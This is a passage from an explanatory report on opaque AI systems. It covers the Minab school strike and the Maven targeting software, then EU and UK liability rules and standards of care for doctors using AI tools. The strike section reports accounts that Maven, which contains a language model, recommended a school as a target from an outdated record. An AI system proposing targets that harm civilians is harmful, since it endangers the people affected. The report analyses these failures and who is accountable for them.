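The lower counts are probably more reliable because they are more detailed. The prosecutor listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician (which adds up to 155, not 156). The independent investigators recorded ages, and 15 of the children were six years old.

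### The checks that failed

The school occupied land that had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that an inner wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the site. The school also got its own entrance, without a security post. American agencies therefore had more than nine years to correct their records.

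According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, gives a similar account based on Bloomberg's reporting, in which some analysts had identified the new walls, entrances and playground, but the information never reached the main database used for targeting. This is worse than a hospital failing to discover a problem it should have known about because it never tested its sepsis alarm, since part of the American military did know.

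Staff also reportedly bypassed warnings telling them to re-verify old entries. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to add newer images, and argues that failing to set up the platforms properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Such warnings are useful because they work even if nobody knows what has changed. But if most entries on a list are old, warnings will be so common that staff may learn to click past them, as nurses learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

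The next check was legal review. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor news report, Albergotti (2026) says the compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have been removed. But a lawyer who saw only the label "IRGC facility" had no reason to object.

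In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this for the Minab strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by Natali Gbele, a researcher in international law, cites a New York Times report on how the target's label should have been checked. The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When that agency's information is out of date, officers are expected to check it against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They apparently did not do so thoroughly enough, which the Times report attributed to the fast pace of the war's first phase.

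Sources disagree about how easily a reviewer could have spotted the school. The UN mission called it "clearly identifiable", whereas Albergotti describes the changes in the satellite images as subtle. A walled building with a sports pitch could belong to a barracks, so one image might not have convinced someone who expected a base that the building was a school. But Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and other journalists identified it from public sources. They already knew which building to look up, but searching for what is at a given address takes little time.

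Time pressure is a weak excuse for attacking a building on a decades-old list without checking it first. Nearly 2,000 targets were reportedly struck in the first four days. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare two images of a site and search for its address, checking 2,000 sites would take 500 hours. A team of 25 analysts working ten hours a day could do that in two days. Some sites would take much longer, but buildings do not move, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so analysts could have checked the buildings before it began.

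### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described its use in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposes how to attack, including which munitions to use.

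Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Albergotti reports that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer cited five people familiar with the matter who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven in the war. By then American forces had hit 5,500 targets.

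The system also contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of what Claude did differ. Albergotti says it quickly scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose an officer asks which sites in a province belong to the IRGC's navy, and the model reads the records and lists ten. It has suggested ten targets, but only by summarising what people wrote in the database, so if one of those records is wrong, the list will be wrong too.

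Maven is both secret and complex, but the label on the school was an ordinary database entry, which anyone with access could read.

### Two accounts of the part AI played

Albergotti's article appeared in March, early in the Pentagon's investigation. Bloomberg described the investigation's findings in September, although the Pentagon had not published them. Chennamkulath summarises Bloomberg's report, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site.

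| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials familiar with the investigation |
| What went wrong with the data | Analysts missed the school or failed to add it to the database | Some analysts noticed the changes, but the main database stayed the same |
| Where the target came from | Probably a list built up over decades | Maven recommended it |
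| Role of AI | Not to blame, and might have prevented the error | Heavy reliance on AI was one of several failures |

Nearly all these sources are anonymous. Bloomberg's were better placed to know the investigation's findings, but the two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Both trace the error to a record that people had failed to update. If Maven drew on that record, it could have recommended the school as a target because the site was already on the old list.

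The published accounts do not show whether "heavy reliance" means that officers trusted Maven's recommendation too much, which would be automation bias, or that Maven produced targets faster than anyone could check them. In the second case, officers might have missed the error even if they distrusted the software. Better training might help with automation bias, but only more analysts or fewer strikes would solve the second problem.

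The same mistake can happen without AI, as it did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Lawfare article argues that the real problem is the Defense Department's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not that process uses AI. Gbele objects to separating human error from the software. She quotes an internal American report that blamed a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", and replies that AI systems influence what people see long before anyone makes a final decision. She also thinks AI can spread a false entry through the targeting process more quickly. This is plausible, but showing that it happened in Minab would require records of what Maven displayed and how long officers looked at it.

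Those records are not public. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 23 October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the investigation was still unpublished and AI's role unresolved. Even if he is right, a human's final decision shows little about AI's influence, since Spanish officers also formally decide every VioGén rating but rarely change the one the system produces.

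### What an explanation would have shown

Suppose Maven did recommend the school and could explain its recommendations perfectly. The explanation might have been that the site was an IRGC facility inside a naval base, and that naval bases were a priority on the first day. An officer who checked these statements against the database would have found that they matched, and would probably have felt more confident about the strike. The explanation could accurately describe how the software used the "IRGC facility" label without showing that the label was false.

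The officer would have learned more from the source and date of each piece of information. If, for example, the screen had shown that nobody had confirmed the label in ten years, he would have had a reason to look at a new image. Software can display dates even if nobody understands how the model inside it works.

Testers checking Maven's accuracy might have missed the error too. If they had used the target database as the answer key, they would have counted the school as a correct recommendation. Similarly, Epic's sepsis model looked accurate when Epic used billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis.

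A better test would compare a random sample of database entries with recent images. But if staff checked 300 entries and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. American forces struck more than 13,660 targets in the war, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), and 1% of that is about 137. A sample can show whether a database has many errors, but it cannot replace a check of each building before an attack. A recent satellite image makes that check possible because it shows the building independently of the record.

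The Minab strike is weak evidence against explainable AI in general. If Maven correctly followed a false record, its reasoning was not at fault. If software instead mistook a school bus in an image for a missile launcher, an explanation might help an officer notice the mistake, though the experiments with X-ray heat maps suggest he could not count on it.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission published its report on 17 September, after American officials had not replied to its requests for information and meetings. The Trump administration had not accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

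The mission found that "the building of the school was the intended point of ...". It rejected the idea that a missile had gone astray or that the school had suffered collateral damage from an attack on the base. Since the building was clearly identifiable as a school, the mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that it was a military target. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard of proof is much lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

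Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as one of a "reckless failure of target verification". Recklessness lies between intention and negligence. A reckless officer knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, whereas a negligent officer fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

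What the Americans knew therefore matters. An officer who never saw the analyst's note could hardly have been reckless in failing to act on it. One who dismissed a warning to re-check an old entry knew about a risk, though he may not have thought it serious if such warnings were common. The Pentagon could probably establish which of these happened, but the mission had no access to the Pentagon's files and had to rely largely on what an attacker could have found out about the building.

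Rona, writing in Lawfare, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is also critical, even though its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. The description of the attack as indiscriminate is one step that needs more argument. The usual example of such an attack is shelling a whole town without aiming at anything military. The missiles in Minab hit the building they were aimed at, and the attackers apparently believed it was military. The mission could argue that someone who has not checked what a building is cannot claim to have aimed at a military target. But this argument would need careful limits, or every mistaken strike after a poor check could become a war crime.

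The finding that the United States failed to verify its target is better supported, because it depends on what information was reasonably available rather than on what any individual knew. That information included new satellite images, public listings and the military's own analyst. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Another Lawfare article argues that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse those responsible.

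Neither finding is likely to bring the families compensation soon. The mission called for full reparations, but its report is not binding and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's inquiry appears to be an administrative investigation under an Army regulation rather than a criminal one.

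### Using AI to check the targets

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The expanded use of AI could help, even though investigators reportedly blamed heavy reliance on AI in the strike. Software could compare old and new images for every entry on a target list, which is tedious when there are thousands of images. It could also search public listings for schools and hospitals, and alert strike planners to an analyst's forgotten note.

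Maven's accuracy is a concern. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, and recognising objects is a different task from noticing that part of a base has become a school. Central Command would need to test Maven on the second task, using sites whose current use has been confirmed independently.

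Suppose ten buildings on a list of 1,000 have become civilian. Software that detects 60% of such changes would find six, and analysts who detect 80% would find eight. Replacing the analysts with the software would leave two more civilian buildings on the list. If both checked every building and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss about one. But analysts may look less carefully once the software has cleared a building, so they should examine at least the older entries before they see the software's result.

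The software also needs information that doesn't come from the target database. If a language model checks the school's label by reading other reports based on the same old entry, it may find five documents that agree and treat them as confirmation. If it finds a discrepancy, someone has to suspend the strike until an analyst resolves it. Otherwise the software's warning could go unread, like the analyst's note about Minab.

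## European Union rules on oversight, explanation and proof

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence since 2024, would not apply to a European army's use of software like Maven. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does apply to hospitals and police forces. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems and divide duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

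The AI Act sets out what these organisations must do before anyone is harmed. Compensation comes under other laws, including a revised Product Liability Directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The European Commission publishes the four articles that deal most directly with opacity as *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*.

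Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the metrics used and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. But the provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", and its performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Because the article requires evidence of reliability more strictly than explanation, an opaque X-ray classifier could probably comply if its instructions were good.

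Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The Pakistani trial of doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard, and providers cannot control the heavy workloads that encourage automation bias.

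It is also unclear how a regulator would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A regulator could give overseers old cases in which the AI's output is known to be wrong and count how many errors they catch, but Article 14 sets no pass mark for such a test.

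Article 14 requires an independent check for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police. The article has no similar rule for a doctor who acts on an AI system's diagnosis.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to believe that it endangers people. The University of Michigan's hospital did much the same when it switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020. But none of the four articles requires a hospital to measure a system's accuracy on its own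 patients before relying on it, which was the check most needed with the sepsis alarm.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A missed cancer can take much longer than that to be discovered, so a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period might delete them before the patient learns of the cancer.

### When the duties begin

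None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the AI Omnibus, partly because technical standards and official guidance were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The new dates depend on which annex of the Act lists the system.

| Type of system | Listed in | Original date | New date |
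|---|---|---|---|
| Police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim; emergency patient triage | Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification, such as most diagnostic software | Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Military targeting software | Excluded | – | – |

Spain's VioGén has the purpose described in the first row. It is less certain that VioGén counts as AI, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and VioGén began as a fixed formula.

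The Omnibus may also reduce the duties for medical devices. It lets the Commission limit requirements such as Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law already protects people at least as well, and according to Osborne Clarke, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. This could spare developers duplicate paperwork, but it will protect patients equally well only if the device rules are as specific about automation bias and the power to override. The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty to teach staff about AI, so organisations now only have to support staff in developing sufficient knowledge rather than ensure they have it.

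### What counts as an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

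This right covers only systems in Annex III, so a patient could not use it to ask about most diagnostic software. It could help a woman whom the police refused protection because of a low risk score, if the software counts as AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so the right probably has little effect before December 2027. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), considers the right essential for accountability and redress. But Article 86 is worded loosely enough that a police force might say only that the score was one of three things the officer considered, without saying why it was low.

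The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court has interpreted this right in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the required information. A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company had to disclose, and thought this included at least the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

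In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that the customer can tell which personal data it used and how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

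The additive model for pneumonia can be written out in full as a baseline and several dozen curves, but few patients could use that formula. A hospital could instead have told an asthma patient that the model would have rated his risk of death higher if he had not had asthma. Any doctor who read that would have seen that something was wrong. For Epic's first sepsis model, a similar explanation might have revealed that a patient's score was high because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

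Software can produce such comparisons for an opaque model too, by changing one input and running the model again. They are much less useful for an X-ray, because nobody can act on knowing that a slightly brighter pixel would have lowered the score. The patient also cannot learn from them how often the model is right. The formula remains useful to experts, such as a lawyer checking a police risk score, and the ruling does not give companies a blanket right to withhold it.

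The ruling directly covers few medical decisions because this right concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A patient could try that argument against a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score.

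### Liability without proof of carelessness

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and some other damage caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

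A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning after release. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it, which could matter for a sepsis alarm. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

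The 1985 directive left injured people struggling to gather evidence, especially about complex technology, according to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The new directive still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it helps her in two ways. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form if that is proportionate. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

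- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and that proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

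### A tumour that the software missed

Suppose in 2027 a German hospital starts using a newly released AI tool that looks for lung tumours on X-rays. The tool finds nothing on a 78-year-old woman's X-ray, and the radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later, another hospital diagnoses her with an advanced tumour that was already visible on the first X-ray.

The missed tumour alone would not win her case, because good tools also miss some tumours and one miss is hardly an obvious malfunction. But an expert's statement that the tumour was visible should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. Suppose the developer promised a sensitivity of 90% in the instructions, but its files show that the tool found only 30 of 50 tumours (60%) in patients over 75. That gap is far too large to be chance. Her lawyers can argue that older patients were entitled to expect something close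 to the promised figure, and they do not need to know why the network does badly on older lungs.

They must then address causation, which seemed to require training a better model to see what it would have displayed. Error rates allow a rougher estimate. If a tool with the promised sensitivity would have found every tumour this one found, plus some others, it is easy to calculate the share of misses due to the shortfall in sensitivity.

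| Real sensitivity | Tumours missed per 100 | Misses a 90% tool would have avoided | Chance that the shortfall explains one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

At 60%, the shortfall probably explains why the tool missed her tumour. A missed tumour is also the typical result of a tool that misses too many, so a court that found a defect should presume causation. The developer would then have to show, for example, that even a good tool would have missed this tumour, or that earlier treatment would not have helped her. The developer would have a much better chance of showing this at 85%. A developer that cannot explain its own network will find the presumption harder to rebut, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim opacity mostly hurts the patient.

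A developer has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it never tested the tool on older patients, it would have no damaging figure to hand over. Her expert could still run the tool on other old patients' X-rays if the court gave him access to it. The developer might also invoke the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence should fail here, because a simple test would have revealed the low sensitivity even if nobody could understand the network.

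A clause that leaves all medical decisions to the doctor, like the one HeartWise relied on in Alabama, would not remove the developer's liability to her, because under the directive a contract cannot limit that liability. The radiologist's carelessness would not reduce it either. If the developer were American, she could also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

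The directive covers only products that reached the market or entered service after 8 December 2026, so the 1985 rules still govern most of the software that hospitals use now, unless later changes are substantial enough to make it a new product. A breach of Article 13 or 14 of the AI Act might be enough for a court to presume a defect, but because of the delay to the Act, a patient harmed by a diagnostic device will have to rely on breaches of other safety rules until August 2028.

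It is harder to determine who made a defective product when each hospital trains the tool on its own patients' data, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. A supplier that designed its model for local training would probably remain liable, because changes that a manufacturer authorises count as within its control.

### How many countries are ready

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many of these will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four of the 27 states were therefore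 ready five days before the deadline, and possibly more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were well advanced in August.

If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Finland also excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Germany mostly keeps. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

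### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Under the new rules, national negligence law still governs claims that a radiologist or hospital used a product carelessly. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output or its failure to produce one.

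The proposal would have given limited help to patients harmed by decision-support software. According to a recital, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice, because proving causation would then be no harder than usual. The experiments on automation bias make that assumption doubtful, because the patient may have to show what the radiologist would have concluded without the software.

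In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act does little for an injured patient, because it gives her no right to compensation and its high-risk duties have not started. Once they do, national courts may use Article 26 as a guide to what a careful hospital does. A hospital that had never monitored its AI tool or trained the staff overseeing it would then find it harder to defend itself.

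Until then, a patient with a claim under the new directive has good reason to sue the developer first, because she can recover full compensation from it without proving that anyone was careless. This resembles what the American Medical Association wants for American doctors, but it does not shield doctors in Europe. National law may let a developer that has paid her reclaim a share from the hospital, and a court would then have to decide whether the radiologist had taken enough care.

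## Proposals for setting the standard of care

European law leaves it to national courts to decide how careful a doctor must be with an AI output, and American and English courts have hardly begun to decide this question. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several standards, which are easiest to compare by applying them to a hypothetical case.

A 50-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors there usually order a CT scan for patients like him, in case the aorta, the body's main artery, has torn. The hospital has an opaque AI tool that predicts whether a scan would find a tear. To test it, the hospital scanned every such patient for a year and compared the results with what the tool and the doctors had each predicted. The scans found a tear in 2% of the patients the tool would not have scanned and 5% of those the doctors would not have scanned. The tool now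 advises against scanning the man, the doctor agrees, and he dies at home of a tear that the scan would have shown.

### Professional custom

If custom sets the standard, the doctor would probably lose, because most of her colleagues would have scanned the patient. Under *Bolam* she could still win by pointing to a responsible group of doctors who skip the scan on the tool's advice, but there may be no such group while the tool is new.

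*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines what the standard of care means for doctors who use AI. According to HealthExec, the paper concludes that doctors take a legal risk if they reject AI advice that matches established guidelines or accept advice that departs from them.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
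|---|---|---|
| AI recommends usual care | Safe | At risk if the patient is harmed |
| AI recommends something else | At risk if the patient is harmed | Safe |

A doctor who provides the usual care is legally safe, whatever the AI advises. Radiology Business notes that the safest use of AI is therefore to confirm what doctors already do. Price and colleagues considered this a problem. If AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may refuse to give it, "in some cases to patients' detriment", as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes them.

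Custom can also excuse a whole profession that has fallen behind. Suppose an AI tool that is more accurate than doctors advises a scan for a patient whom doctors would not usually scan. A doctor who ignored the advice would be following custom, and so could be excused even if the patient died.

American courts can hold a company liable even when it followed its industry's usual practice. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. Like most tugs, they carried no radios, and their crews passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather without knowing that a gale was coming. Two barges sank off New Jersey. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against the tugs' owner. (The barges' owner was also liable because their pumps had failed.) Judge Learned Hand wrote for the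 court that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The case is a weaker precedent for AI than for other equipment, because a tug owner could judge a radio's usefulness by listening to it, but a hospital has to test an opaque tool to learn whether it is useful. A court could reasonably criticise hospitals for ignoring a tool that good trials had shown to save lives, but not for ignoring one supported only by the supplier's claims.

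Price and colleagues expected custom to change in stages. Doctors would be able to defend themselves by saying they had followed AI long before courts held them liable for rejecting it. The first stage may not come soon. In focus groups that Gerke's team later held with 18 American and European surgeons, participants did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so (Medical Economics, 2025).

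### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It deals with harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind courts, but judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

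The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that England needs no new liability regime for AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. The *Bolam* test still applies, and a court would hear experts on what a reasonable doctor would have done given the same task and situation. A doctor who does not understand her AI tool well enough will find it harder to show that she took reasonable care. A radiologist could also be negligent for not using a tool that finds tumours effectively, especially if the decision not to use it does not withstand logical analysis.

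Legal Futures quotes the statement as requiring professionals to be able to explain "(at a minimum, in broad terms)" how their AI works, but it is not obvious how anyone can understand an opaque tool well enough to do so. For the chest pain tool, the requirement would have to mean knowing what it predicts, which patients the hospital tested it on and how often its advice was wrong. This fits the statement's expectation, reported by Mandagere (2026) in *You could be liable for not using AI*, that courts will concentrate on a program's training data and the tests of its outputs where even the developers do not know how it works.

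A more serious difficulty is that the man's family might receive no compensation. If the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, a negligence claim against her fails. Software on its own probably does not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although a scanner with AI built into it might. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product. An NHS hospital cannot avoid its own duty to the patient by blaming the developer, but the family would still have to show that somebody had been careless.

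The taskforce replies that negligence law is flexible enough to hold the right party liable. Mandagere gives the example of a developer who knew, or should have known, that its tool probably made errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. That developer may itself owe the patient a duty of care. Experts can also fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment, such as rerunning the tool on the man's data. The statement even suggests that courts might relax the rules on causation where a black box makes it impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. That seems optimistic, since the UK Supreme Court has kept the main exception to those rules narrow.

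### Whether a doctor must defer to a better machine

Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require doctors to use them in some areas of medicine. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) rejects the idea that doctors have a general duty to follow the better machine. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one treating the patient. It may also improve results overall while doing worse for a minority of patients who were poorly represented in the training data.

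Berz would impose a duty to follow AI advice only if four conditions are met:

- Regulators have approved the tool.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, has endorsed it.
- It suits the patient in question.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced this output.

A doctor who departed from the tool's advice would have to give a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the tool does badly on patients like hers.

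Nobody had endorsed the chest pain tool, so on this view the doctor was free to ignore it and order the scan. Following it would have been easier to defend if NICE had recommended it. But Berz adds that when the consequences are grave, the doctor may have to investigate further just because the output has no discernible reason. If an examination or laboratory test independently confirms the output, she may rely on it even though nobody can explain it.

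A weakness in the argument about individual doctors is that few have records a court could use to determine whether they are better or worse than average. A doctor who wants to rely on her superior skill should need some evidence of it, just as the tool does.

The fourth condition is also hard to defend in its strict form. Under it, a tool with excellent results in a randomised trial could never create a duty if its reasons stayed hidden, and patients might die because doctors were free to ignore it. Berz suggests that doctors could use heat maps and Shapley values to interpret outputs, but in experiments heat maps have often failed to help doctors catch errors. Berz accepts that such aids can overwhelm doctors, and proposes that screens also show how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. This information would probably help more than a heat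 map, and a developer can supply it for an opaque model.

Berz's proposal on missing evidence is easier to accept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. Berz would apply the same approach to AI, so that a defendant who uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". If the hospital had not kept the tool's output or any note of why the doctor agreed with it, the court could draw conclusions in the family's favour.

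Case law already limits the risk, which hospitals might raise as an objection, that they would be punished for lacking records no opaque tool can produce. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital can store the patient's data, the output and the software version, which would let an expert repeat the calculation, but it cannot store an explanation that the tool never produced.

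### Standards with and without explanations

*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Abhishek Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that good care does not require an explanation of a model's output. Three common objections to opaque models are that doctors cannot know when to rely on them, that patients cannot share in decisions based on them, and that nobody can be held accountable for the results. Mishra argues that each objection is either mistaken or can be met without an interpretable model. Requiring one could reduce accuracy, particularly with images. He also doubts that such models will keep up with opaque ones, because interpretable models depend on how well people understand a disease, and that understanding is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing power.

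The pneumonia project is the most awkward case for this position, because a readable model exposed the asthma error. Mishra could answer that a hospital can investigate how doctors treated the patients in its data without an interpretable model. The chest pain test avoids that kind of error because the hospital scanned everyone, whatever the doctors or the tool predicted.

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by considering how liability affects doctors' behaviour. It compares two extremes, an "Oracle" that gives no reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains itself as well as another doctor would.

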